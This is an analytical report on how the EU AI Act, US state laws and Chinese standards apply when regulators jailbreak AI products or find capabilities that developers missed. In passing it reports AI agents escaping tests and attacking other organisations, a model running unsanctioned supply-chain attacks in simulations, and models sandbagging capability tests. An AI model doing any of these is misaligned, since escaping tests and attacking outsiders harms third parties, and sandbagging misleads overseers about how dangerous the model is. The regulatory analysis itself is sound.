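In February 2026 the UK's AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, against the best-defended systems. Testers with a universal jailbreak could measure *B* on all 100 tasks without inventing a new bypass for each, but they would learn nothing about *R* or *U*.

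In September 2026 AISI published a different kind of test, which measured how often GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations. These attacks reach a target by tampering with software the target relies on. Astra carried them out more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

This finding is mainly about what the model tends to do. It also shows that Astra *can* carry out such an attack in a simulation, but how often it attacks does not measure its capability, because a model that does not attack may still be able to.

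None of these tests was an enforcement proceeding. AISI cannot compel a company to take part, and CAISI tested DeepSeek because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate advanced Chinese models. CAISI notes that Z.ai had published no results on GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities or safeguards. Without a developer's score to compare with CAISI's, even a very high result could not have shown that Z.ai had measured those capabilities wrongly.

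## Which duty was breached under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, a re-test can lead to an order or a fine. The AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry a *systemic risk*. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the Act's definition: such a risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market, for example through its effects on public health or security. Article 55(1) requires the developer, which the Act calls the "provider", to do four things:

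- (a) evaluate the model, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing;
- (b) assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- (c) keep track of serious incidents and report them;
- (d) protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

A re-test that harms nobody is not a serious incident, so the dispute will be about (a), (b) and possibly (d).

### Matching the results to the duties

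An *assessment duty* is a duty to find out how dangerous a model is, using adequate tests. A *mitigation duty* is a duty to keep the risk acceptable, for example with robust safeguards. Article 55(1) contains both. The assessment duty comes from point (a) and the requirement in point (b) to assess risks, and the mitigation duty comes from the requirement in point (b) to mitigate them.

In the earlier example, the threshold *T* is 50 and the developer reported *D* = 30. If a thorough test gives *U* = 60, and the developer's figure was lower because its own test was shallow, the European Commission should look at the assessment duty. If the developer had correctly reported 55 but users could easily get past its filters, the Commission should look at the mitigation duty.

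Weak safeguards are not always a breach. The developer has to mitigate systemic risk, and if the model really can solve only 33 of the 100 tasks, that risk may be acceptable even when its refusals fail. The Commission therefore needs evidence about capability even if it accuses a developer only of weak safeguards. The easiest evidence to use is the developer's own rating. OpenAI, for example, rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, so it could hardly argue that the model has no dangerous capabilities for its safeguards to block.

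Adversarial testing complicates this division. It means attacking a model, or the system around it, to find out where it fails, and the Act makes it part of evaluation. The text on the European Commission's *Recital 114* page also puts it there, and expects developers to evaluate a model in particular before it first goes on the market. (Recitals introduce an EU law and explain its purpose. They help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own.)

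Suppose the developer that correctly reported 55 and declared its model above the threshold adds a filter and trained refusals, but never tries the jailbreaks that researchers have published. The regulator's testers get through with the third one they try. The developer judged the capability correctly but failed to look for an easy jailbreak, so it may have breached its evaluation duty under (a) as well as its mitigation duty under (b). If the Commission decided only that a developer "breached its evaluation duty", without specifying which evaluation was inadequate, the public would not know which failure occurred.

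The duties also overlap when a developer underestimates its model's capability. If it chooses safeguards suited to a model that scores 30, but its model scores 60, the developer may have failed to mitigate the risk because it failed to assess it.

| What the re-test and the developer's records show | Duty probably breached |
|---|---|
| Capability correctly placed above the threshold; developer attacked its own safeguards thoroughly; regulator still got through easily | Mitigation under (b) |
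| Capability correctly placed above the threshold; developer never tried well-known jailbreaks | Evaluation under (a) and mitigation under (b) |
| Capability missed because of careless tests; safeguards held | Evaluation under (a) and assessment under (b) |
| Capability missed because of careless tests; safeguards failed | Evaluation under (a) and both halves of (b) |
| Capability missed despite careful tests | Perhaps none at release, but the developer must reassess once it learns of the result |
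| Capability correctly placed well below the threshold; safeguards failed | Probably none |

### Is a jailbreak a cybersecurity failure?

The European Commission's *Recital 115* page lists "circumvention of safety measures" among the things a model's cybersecurity protection should consider, alongside leaks, theft and cyberattacks. A jailbreak circumvents a safety measure, so on a plain reading the Commission could also bring it under (d).

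The rest of the recital supports a narrower reading. It gives examples of protection such as securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets through operational security and access controls. These measures keep intruders out of a company's computers, whereas someone who jailbreaks a chatbot usually has a valid account and sends it text. The Code also separates the two, covering unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft under its security commitment and jailbreaking under safety mitigations. The security commitment also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. If resistance to jailbreaks were only a security matter, signatories could ignore it for those models.

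The Commission could also cite (d), the cybersecurity duty, but it would gain little, because (b) already covers weak safeguards. The cybersecurity duty would matter more if the testers had got in through a flaw in the company's account system.

A missed capability may have more to do with (d) than a jailbreak does. Under the Code's Measure 6.1, developers decide which attackers their security must withstand, taking the model's capabilities into account. A company that thinks its model scores 30 may not protect the weights against criminals who would want to steal a model that scores 60.

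### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code is voluntary, and the Commission fines developers for infringing the Act, not for departing from the Code. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, although following it is not conclusive proof. The European Commission says that most developers of the most advanced models have signed. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and names Meta as the most prominent company that did not sign.

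Companies that have not signed the Code have the same duties under Article 55 but must show in their own way that they fulfil them. Christoph reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, they can expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail. The Commission will probably still compare their tests with the Code, since it has no other standard as detailed.

Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3.2 are the relevant provisions for a missed capability. Under Measure 3.2, signatories evaluate their models with methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing to find the limits of what the model can do. Appendix 3.2 sets the same standard for elicitation, which should minimise the risks of under-elicitation and sandbagging. Appendix 3.4 adds that testing teams need enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that artificially lower capability estimates.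 A signatory that counted 40 refusals as failures and reported 30 would have directly departed from Appendix 3.4.

Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test their safeguards more thoroughly the more their decision to release the model depends on them. The tests must include attacks such as jailbreaking. A developer whose model scores 55 against a threshold of 50 depends heavily on its safeguards, while one whose model scores 10 hardly depends on them and can reasonably spend less time attacking them.

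Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin when a developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for mistakes in the assessment, such as under-elicitation, and separately for safeguards that people circumvent or switch off. In setting it, the developer should consider, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been. If outside testers scored a company's last two models about 1.5 times as high as the company did, and the company scores its new model at 38, it should plan for about 57, which is over the threshold.

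A developer with good tests and good filters can still fail by leaving too small a margin below the threshold. Suppose it tests its model very well, gets a score of 48 and releases the model as safely below 50. If better methods later bring the score to 58, the original measurement may still have been as good as anyone could have made it at the time. The developer's mistake was to treat 48 as safe, which falls under the assessing half of (b) in the Act.

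The main provision on weak safeguards is Measure 5.1, which requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust" under attack, considering how the developer releases the model. "Sufficiently" leaves a lot of room for argument. A bypass that took six specialists four months would be little evidence of a breach, but one that took a beginner ten minutes would probably show a breach if the capability is dangerous.

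Measure 7.3 also requires a signatory's report to the AI Office to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model fully elicited, and to describe the limitations of those safeguards. The Commission should read this comparison before it alleges a breach, because it shows whether the developer claimed that the fully elicited model posed little risk.

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its report after the re-test if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. The Code's examples include developments suggesting that the assessment was "materially inaccurate", and a *U* of 60 against a *D* of 30 would fit that description. A jailbreak is not among the examples, but it would also require an update if the justification depended on the safeguard that failed. The Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" for the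 update and sets no fixed deadline.

The update involves a new risk assessment, but the developer can keep any parts of the old one that are still sound. A developer that correctly reported 55 can keep its capability tests and concentrate on its filters. A developer that reported 30 for a model that scores 60 has to replace its capability tests and reconsider everything that depended on them.

### What the Commission has to prove

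According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the usual cap on fines, 3% of turnover or €15 million, applies whichever part of Article 55 the developer breached. But the Commission has to find that the developer infringed the Act intentionally or negligently, and the evidence for that depends on which breach it alleges.

| | The developer missed a capability | The safeguards were weak |
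|---|---|---|
| **Main evidence** | *R*, *U* and the developer's test records | *B*, the skill and time the bypass took, and evidence that the capability is dangerous |
| **Signs of negligence** | Shallow elicitation, refusals counted as failures, no safety margin | A published jailbreak that still works, no testing under attack |
| **Natural remedy** | Repeat the assessment, and perhaps withdraw the model until it is finished | Repair the filter or restrict access |

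Intent will usually be easier to show for weak safeguards than for a misjudged capability. If an outside researcher reported a jailbreak in March, the developer's engineers confirmed it in April and it still worked in August, the developer knew about the weakness and kept selling the product. To show that a developer intentionally misjudged a capability, the Commission would need something like an internal message in which someone told the testers to stop before the score reached 50.

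The European Commission must send a developer preliminary findings and let it respond before imposing a fine. Article 7 of the Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 gives the developer at least 21 days to respond in up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The Commission may disregard anything that arrives late. Twenty-one days should be enough to collect filter logs but may be too short to repeat a capability test, since the Code's figure of 20 business days for most evaluations is about 28 calendar days. A developer accused of missing a capability therefore has good reason to ask for an extension, which the regulation allows.

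Article 8 gives the developer access to the Commission's file once it has received the findings. The developer gets every document that the findings mention, with confidential passages removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole file without redactions. The Commission's internal documents are excluded, and the regulation does not specify whether jailbreak transcripts count as internal. The developer would need the transcripts to find out whether the testers supplied some of the skill, and it has no record of its own if the Commission had it switch off its logs. Citing the full transcripts in the findings would make the Commission's case more credible and would oblige the Commission to give them to the developer.

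The preliminary findings also limit what the Commission can punish. If the Commission accuses a developer only of missing a capability, and the developer proves that its capability score was right, the Commission would presumably need to issue new findings before fining it for weak filters. The developer would not yet have had a chance to answer that accusation. The Commission can avoid this delay by making both accusations at the start, with separate evidence for each.

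Obstruction carries the same maximum fine. Christoph gives a lower cap of 1% of turnover for withholding information or access, but ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* puts these failures under the 3% cap. So a developer has little to gain by refusing access to an unsafeguarded version of its model to keep the Commission from measuring *U*.

### Orders that do not require a breach

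The Commission can sometimes demand better safeguards without deciding which duty a developer breached, or showing that it breached any. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it may request that a developer implement mitigation measures if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. If the Commission's testers bypass a product's safeguards and score *B* = 60, they can raise that concern whether the developer missed the capability or knew about it and safeguarded it poorly. A developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with the request can be fined.

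The concern has to come from an evaluation by the Commission or by experts it appointed. A jailbreak by a newspaper or the UK's AI Security Institute would not be enough, though it could give the Commission a reason to begin an evaluation.

Under Article 93, the Commission could demand a stronger filter without proving a breach, but it has no equally clear power to make the developer repeat its capability tests. The article lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain duties for general-purpose models that do not depend on systemic risk, but it does not mention Article 55. Repeating a test is also not obviously a "mitigation measure".

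The Commission can get a new assessment indirectly. It can measure the capability itself, fine the developer for breaching Article 55, or use its separate power under Article 93 to restrict, withdraw or recall the model and make the model's return depend on a new assessment. A signatory to the Code of Practice should reassess the model anyway, because Measure 4.2 requires a developer whose model poses an unacceptable risk to add mitigations, repeat the risk assessment, and restrict or withdraw the model where necessary.

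The developer can also offer mitigation measures during a structured dialogue with the AI Office. The Commission can then make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the rules.

A settlement of this kind is risky if the Commission has measured only *B*. With *B* = 25 and *D* = 30, it might accept a promise of stronger filters and close the case, although the model can actually solve 60 tasks. Article 6 of the European Commission's regulation partly addresses this risk by letting the Commission reopen closed proceedings if its decision relied on incomplete or incorrect information, if the developer breaks its commitments, or if the model's systemic risk changes significantly. But someone would first have to measure *U*, and nobody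 has much reason to do that once the case is closed.

The Commission can order interim measures under Article 5(3) of the same regulation, including keeping a model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the developer appears at first sight to have broken the law. After one successful jailbreak, the Commission will often find it easiest to allege a breach of the mitigation duty, particularly if the developer has already declared the capability dangerous. To allege that the developer failed to assess the model, it would need a score above both *D* and *T* and some sign that the original tests were inadequate.

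Developers might challenge the Commission's power to impose interim measures. Article 93 does not mention them, and the Commission introduced them in a regulation meant to set out procedures for evaluations and fines. The provision also covers only the period before proceedings open and sets no limit on how long the measures can last.

### How developers might defend themselves

A developer that knows every model can be jailbroken should allow for this in its safety margin. That every model can be jailbroken is also the most predictable defence against a charge of weak safeguards, and it has some force because the Code requires only "sufficiently" robust safeguards. But if the release was acceptable only as long as nobody found a jailbreak, and the developer expected someone to find one, then by its own argument it should not have accepted the risk.

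The developer might also argue that its monitoring would have caught a real attacker. Whether this defence works depends on how the Commission ran the test. If the Commission had the developer switch off the logs, the result is little evidence of how well the monitoring works. The Commission should therefore measure *B* through an ordinary account with all monitoring on. If the testers worked that way for three weeks and the developer never noticed, the defence fails.

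A developer accused of missing a capability will probably argue that its tests were as good as anyone's at the time. This is a strong defence against a charge of negligence if its records support it. But signatories to the Code have accepted a "state of the art" standard, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice, so testing a model the way competitors do may not be enough. The Commission could also still demand mitigation under Article 93, even if the original tests were good.

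A signatory may also argue that it followed the Code. The Commission should take this seriously, because many people will not see a company as negligent if it carefully followed a standard written for the purpose. But the Code states explicitly that adherence does not prove compliance. The signatory would also have to show that it did what the Code requires, which is hard to prove when the Code uses terms such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently robust".

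Some defences depend on what counts as the model. Article 55 regulates models, so a developer could object that the testers jailbroke a product whose filters are not part of the model. But under Recital 114, the duties apply whether the developer offers the model on its own or builds it into a system or product. The Code also lists input and output filters as examples of safety mitigations. A developer could also repeat its objection to *U*, that it never sold the unsafeguarded version. For signatories, the Code's definition of "model" generally includes versions with few or no safeguards if they contribute to the systemic risk. A company that has not signed could make this objection more strongly.

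The developer could also claim that the regulator's testers added the ability themselves. This claim can fully answer a charge of misjudgment, and only a careful record of what the testers added can refute it.

Finally, the Commission does not have to wait for an attack, because the duty under (b) is to assess and mitigate *risk*. The developer might point out that nobody was hurt, and that may affect how urgent the case is. The Commission still has to show that the risk is systemic. A working method for attacking many hospitals would probably be enough, but one bad answer about one old server would not.

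### Enforcement by November 2026

Before its powers began, the Commission depended on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on access to Mythos. The Commission added 38 people to the AI Office just before enforcement started on 2 August, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press story carried by KIRO 7.

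The first cases have been about AI agents that broke out of tests and attacked other organisations, not about jailbreaks. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. According to Mondaq, the Commission sent formal requests for information in late August. One set covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. Another went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

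In October the press began to call this an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that people disagreed about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* cites legal experts who think the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. A developer could not use the experts' argument as a defence for a jailbroken model it was already selling.

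On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that it asked how many incidents had occurred, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge, said the companies had answered the August requests and the AI Office was analysing the replies. She also admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Commission always starts with requests for information but can also open investigations. This suggests that it had not yet opened formal proceedings, despite the October headlines. Neither newspaper reported a fine.

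The answers to the August requests could still matter in a future jailbreak case. If they describe how each company tested its models and what its outside evaluators could use, the Commission may already have some of the records it would need to show that a developer missed a capability.

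## Which duty was breached under American state laws and Chinese rules

In Europe, the Commission must show that a developer did too little to assess or contain a risk. California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish their own safety rules and penalise those that break their rules or misrepresent the risk, but these states do not set a standard for how well developers must assess or contain it. China counts how often a service refuses. A jailbreak may therefore reveal a breach of the mitigation duty in Europe but no breach in California, or the reverse.

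### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). It covers models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, requires them to:

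- publish and comply with a safety framework, which describes how they assess models against capability thresholds, apply mitigations and use outside assessors;
- publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, with the results, by the time they release a new model;
- make no "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, their management of it, or their compliance with the framework;
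- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

The duties in this list require a model to be safe, and a test to be good, only by the developer's own standards. Unlike the vetoed SB 1047, the statute does not require reasonable care. It mentions due care only in its introductory findings, as something collective safety will partly depend on. The developer chooses the thresholds, the tests and the safeguards. If a large developer fails to follow its own framework, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

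### Weak safeguards in California

Suppose two companies sell models that score 55 against a threshold of 50, and both correctly classify their models as above it. They use the same filter, and a beginner gets past it in ten minutes with a published jailbreak. One company promised in its framework not to sell any model above the threshold until its filter withstands every published jailbreak, so it has broken its framework and therefore the law. The other promised "safeguards proportionate to the risk". The Attorney General would have to argue that a filter this weak is not proportionate, which may be right but is harder to prove.

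The wording of the promise also determines what a jailbreak can show. If a company's framework commits it only to having specialists attack the filter for four weeks before release, and they do so, a later bypass is not a breach. If they stop after two days, the company has broken its promise even if nobody ever gets past the filter. The Attorney General would then rely on the company's records, and the jailbreak would only be a reason to ask for them.

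SB 53 therefore gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible, though it limits this somewhat. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it cannot quietly drop a promise. A framework that omits a required subject may also fail to qualify as a "compliant document", which is a separate violation. But the statute only requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and a few general sentences might satisfy that.

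A developer can also violate its framework even when the model is harmless. If it promised a filter for every model and released one without it, it is in breach even if that model scores 10. Weak safeguards on such a model would probably not breach the AI Act. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so it might be small. Many frameworks also tie safeguards to capability thresholds, so the developer may not have promised any for a model that scores 10.

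Apart from the framework, a jailbreak may show that a developer's public claims about its safeguards were false. Precise claims are safer for the developer. For example, OpenAI's published refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra shows that about one request in twelve got through in its tests with cyber jailbreaks. A regulator that found another successful jailbreak could hardly call that figure misleading. A developer that had claimed its product "cannot be used for cyberattacks" would find its statement much harder to defend.

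### A missed capability in California

In the recurring example, a developer reports a score of 30 and announces that its model is below the threshold of 50, but a thorough re-test gives 60. The announcement was false, and the error was surely material, since the threshold determines which safeguards the model needs. But the ban on false statements does not apply to statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". An analysis by the California State Assembly lists this exception among the amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

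The exception requires both good faith and reasonableness. A developer that tested carefully should meet both conditions, even though its answer was wrong. If it instead counted refusals as failures, it may have sincerely believed its score of 30, but it would struggle to show that publishing that score was reasonable. The exception thus serves much the same purpose as negligence does under the AI Act.

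However, SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements, not a developer's failure to follow its framework. If the company promised in its framework to test a helpful-only version but tested only the product that refuses, the Attorney General could sue without proving that the score was wrong. The state would not need *R* or *U*, because the test log would show the breach.

A careful developer that missed the capability probably breached no duty at release. SB 53 does not expressly require the developer to correct its published summary after a re-test, unless it releases a new or substantially modified model or its framework promises a correction. But if the developer saw the score of 60 and kept telling customers that the model was below the threshold, those new statements would hardly be reasonable.

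The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to all developers of models this large, but the penalty clause names only those with more than $500 million in revenue.

### Which dangers count

"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow definition in SB 53. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the model must contribute to it in one of these ways:

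- by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

This excludes some of the most natural results of a jailbreak. If a product writes attack code and a hacker runs it, the hacker is supervising the attack, so the case does not clearly fall under the definition. The regulator would need to show that the model could carry out the attack by itself. A plan for an attack with a conventional bomb, like the plans GAO's investigators obtained, also falls outside the list, as does information publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than this kind of AI model.

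A developer's framework may cover more dangers than these, as company frameworks often do for hacking. The developer could argue that only the parts on catastrophic risk are binding, because the statute defines a framework as protocols for managing that risk. The Attorney General could reply that the company published a single document under the law and must follow all of it.

### Is a harmless bypass a reportable incident?

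A regulator's successful jailbreak is generally not a critical safety incident under the statute. Three of the four kinds of incident it lists require actual harm: death or injury caused by unauthorised access to the model's weights, death or injury caused by a loss of control over the model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. According to the Assembly's analysis, an amendment narrowed certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Testers who obtain a dangerous answer and store it securely have not caused such harm.

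The remaining kind does not require an injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A jailbreak does not fit this kind either, because it involves a user deceiving the model, not the model deceiving its developer.

The statute's deception provision might cover a missed capability, though. If a model deliberately underperformed in its developer's capability test, it deceived the developer about how dangerous it was. The statute exempts deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but an ordinary test of hacking skill is not designed to elicit deception. The wording leaves room for the developer to object that a capability test is neither a control nor monitoring. If that objection fails, the developer must report the underperformance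 within 15 days of discovering it, even though it never has to report a jailbreak that hurt nobody.

Members of the public can also submit reports, and a tester could try to report a jailbreak that way. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, as WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reported. Both laws copy most of California's text, including the definition of catastrophic risk, the kinds of incident and the good-faith exception.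 The analysis of the two failures is therefore nearly the same in all three states.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| **Tests and safeguards** | Developer must follow its published framework | The same, but the framework must go into detail | The same as California, with a yearly independent audit |
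| **Time to report an incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| **Who can sue for these penalties** | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| **State power to test models** | None in the statute | None in the statute | None in the statute |

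The differences in wording could still affect a case. The Act, as printed in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. The company that promised only "safeguards proportionate to the risk" might satisfy California's law but not New York's, even before anyone tried to jailbreak its product.

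New York also creates an office for this law within its Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad. The office can penalize a developer that fails to file a disclosure statement, but only the Attorney General can sue one for breaking its framework or making a false statement. The rulemaking power may matter more for re-tests, because the office can consider additional reporting and publication requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". It could perhaps require developers to report serious jailbreaks that hurt nobody, or to publish which version of a model they tested.

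Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the result. The auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days and send one to the state.

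An auditor of this kind could find a missed capability without running any tests. If the framework promised tests of a helpful-only version and the log contains 40 refusals, the auditor should report a deviation. But the audit is about compliance, so if the developer had perfectly followed a weak framework, the auditor would have to report that the developer complied. The Act gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work. That might include a helpful-only version if the auditor wanted to repeat a test, although the developer could argue that the records were enough.

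### Can a state re-test a model?

None of the three statutes lets a state demand access to a model, with or without safeguards. State officials can open an ordinary account, as GAO's investigators did, and measure *S* and *B*. Those measurements may show that a filter does not work as promised in the framework, but they will seldom prove that the developer missed a dangerous capability.

For anything more, a state depends on the developer's cooperation, evidence it obtains in a lawsuit or people inside the company. Some of the evidence should survive because Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a California developer that redacts part of a published document to keep the full version for five years. SB 53 also prohibits developers from punishing employees responsible for managing these risks for reporting a violation to the Attorney General with reasonable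 cause. An engineer who knew that the testers had stopped early could give the state better evidence than further jailbreaks would.

The statutes at least do not discourage a developer from cooperating with state testers. Giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count as "deploying" it, so a company could give the testers a helpful-only version without having to publish a new report.

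A state that wins such a case collects a penalty. The laws do not provide for taking a jailbroken model off the market, and the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 was based on federal export controls instead.

### China's refusal tests

Article 17 of China's Interim Measures on generative AI requires providers of some services to carry out a security assessment. According to SESEC, a European project on standardisation in China, the standard for this assessment is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), issued by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Providers submit the results when they file their services with the authorities.

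A national standard with almost the same title, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The English translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) gives these tests for a model's output:

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
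| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |
| Content across all listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |

With samples of 300 questions each, a model may answer at most 15 that it should refuse and refuse at most 15 that it should answer. A developer therefore cannot pass by making its model refuse everything. The American and European rules have no comparable limit on refusals.

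Under these tests, a weak refusal is a failure in itself. A model that answers 30 of the 300 forbidden questions fails even if all 30 answers are useless, while a model that could break into a bank's network passes the refusal test if it declines 290. To repeat the test, a regulator needs a score similar to the ordinary score, *S*, that counts refusals instead of solved tasks. The regulator does not need a version of the model without safeguards, because the model's underlying capability does not affect the result.

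The forbidden subjects also differ from those in the other laws. The refusal questions must cover 17 types of risk, including incitement to subvert state power, promotion of terrorism, obscenity and several forms of discrimination. The list does not name hacking or weapons development, although "endangering national security" or the category for other illegal content might cover them. TC260-003 did ask providers to pay attention to the possible use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but this request was in its general provisions and had no pass mark.

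Suppose a developer files a refusal rate of 97%, and a regulator draws 300 new questions and gets 240 refusals, or 80%. The sampling error is about 2 points, so chance cannot explain the difference. The standard sets the size and subjects of the question banks but not the questions, so the regulator may have asked harder ones. The model still fails on this sample. The developer misjudged the strength of the model's refusals, not what the model can do.

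A single jailbreak proves much less, because the pass mark allows some failures and the refusal test does not require testers to disguise their questions. A model could pass by refusing 97% of undisguised questions and still answer nearly all of them when jailbroken.

Other parts of the standard fit a jailbreak better. Providers must continuously monitor inputs to prevent malicious attacks, including adversarial ones, and set rules for suspending users who repeatedly enter illegal content. If testers made several hundred attempts in a day without interruption, the monitoring evidently did not work well. But assessors check this monitoring by reading documents and logs, so a provider with the right paperwork might pass despite the jailbreak.

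The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. Under that definition, a provider could not rely on an output filter to pass the content test.

The consequences of a failed test are less clear. *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), a catalogue entry for the standard, lists it as "recommended", so failing to meet the standard is not automatically a breach of law. The authorities can still use it as a reference when they review filings or test services. The translators add that nobody knows how enforceable its stricter measures are, given fierce competition and rapid model releases in China's AI industry.

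### The duties compared

The table includes Article 55 of the AI Act for comparison.

| Law | What the duty attaches to | What a bypass proves | What a missed capability proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 55** | Assessment and safeguards | A breach of the mitigation duty, if the capability is dangerous and the safeguards were too weak for it | A breach of the assessment duty, if the tests were inadequate |
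| **California SB 53** | Statements: the published framework, risk summaries and other claims about catastrophic risk | A breach only if the framework promised stronger safeguards, or the developer made an unreasonable claim about them | A breach if the developer skipped promised tests, or if its published claim was false and unreasonable |
| **New York RAISE Act** | The same statements, with a more detailed framework | The same as in California; a detailed promise is easier to enforce | The same as in California |
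| **Illinois SB 315** | The same statements, with a yearly audit of compliance from 2028 | The same as in California; also a reason for the auditor to examine the safeguards | The same as in California; the auditor may find the skipped tests |
| **China, GB/T 45654-2025** | Output: refusals and the content of answers | Little from one bypass, except about monitoring; the model fails if it answers more than 5% of the sampled questions it should refuse | Nothing |

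## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in public use, the first time it had done so. The order against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came three days after the model's release and followed a report that Amazon researchers had jailbroken it.

### A capability that Anthropic had declared

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms, explaining in the system card that it did so because of the model's "powerful capabilities". Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to a few trusted partners, beginning with those in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their software.

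Fable 5 passes blocked requests about hacking or biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported at the launch. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's early data showed that at least 95% of sessions never used this fallback. But a customer who asked for help with hacking would usually get it from Opus 4.8. On a hacking test, the ordinary score, *S*, should be close to Opus 4.8's, and the unsafeguarded score, *U*, should be close to Mythos 5's.

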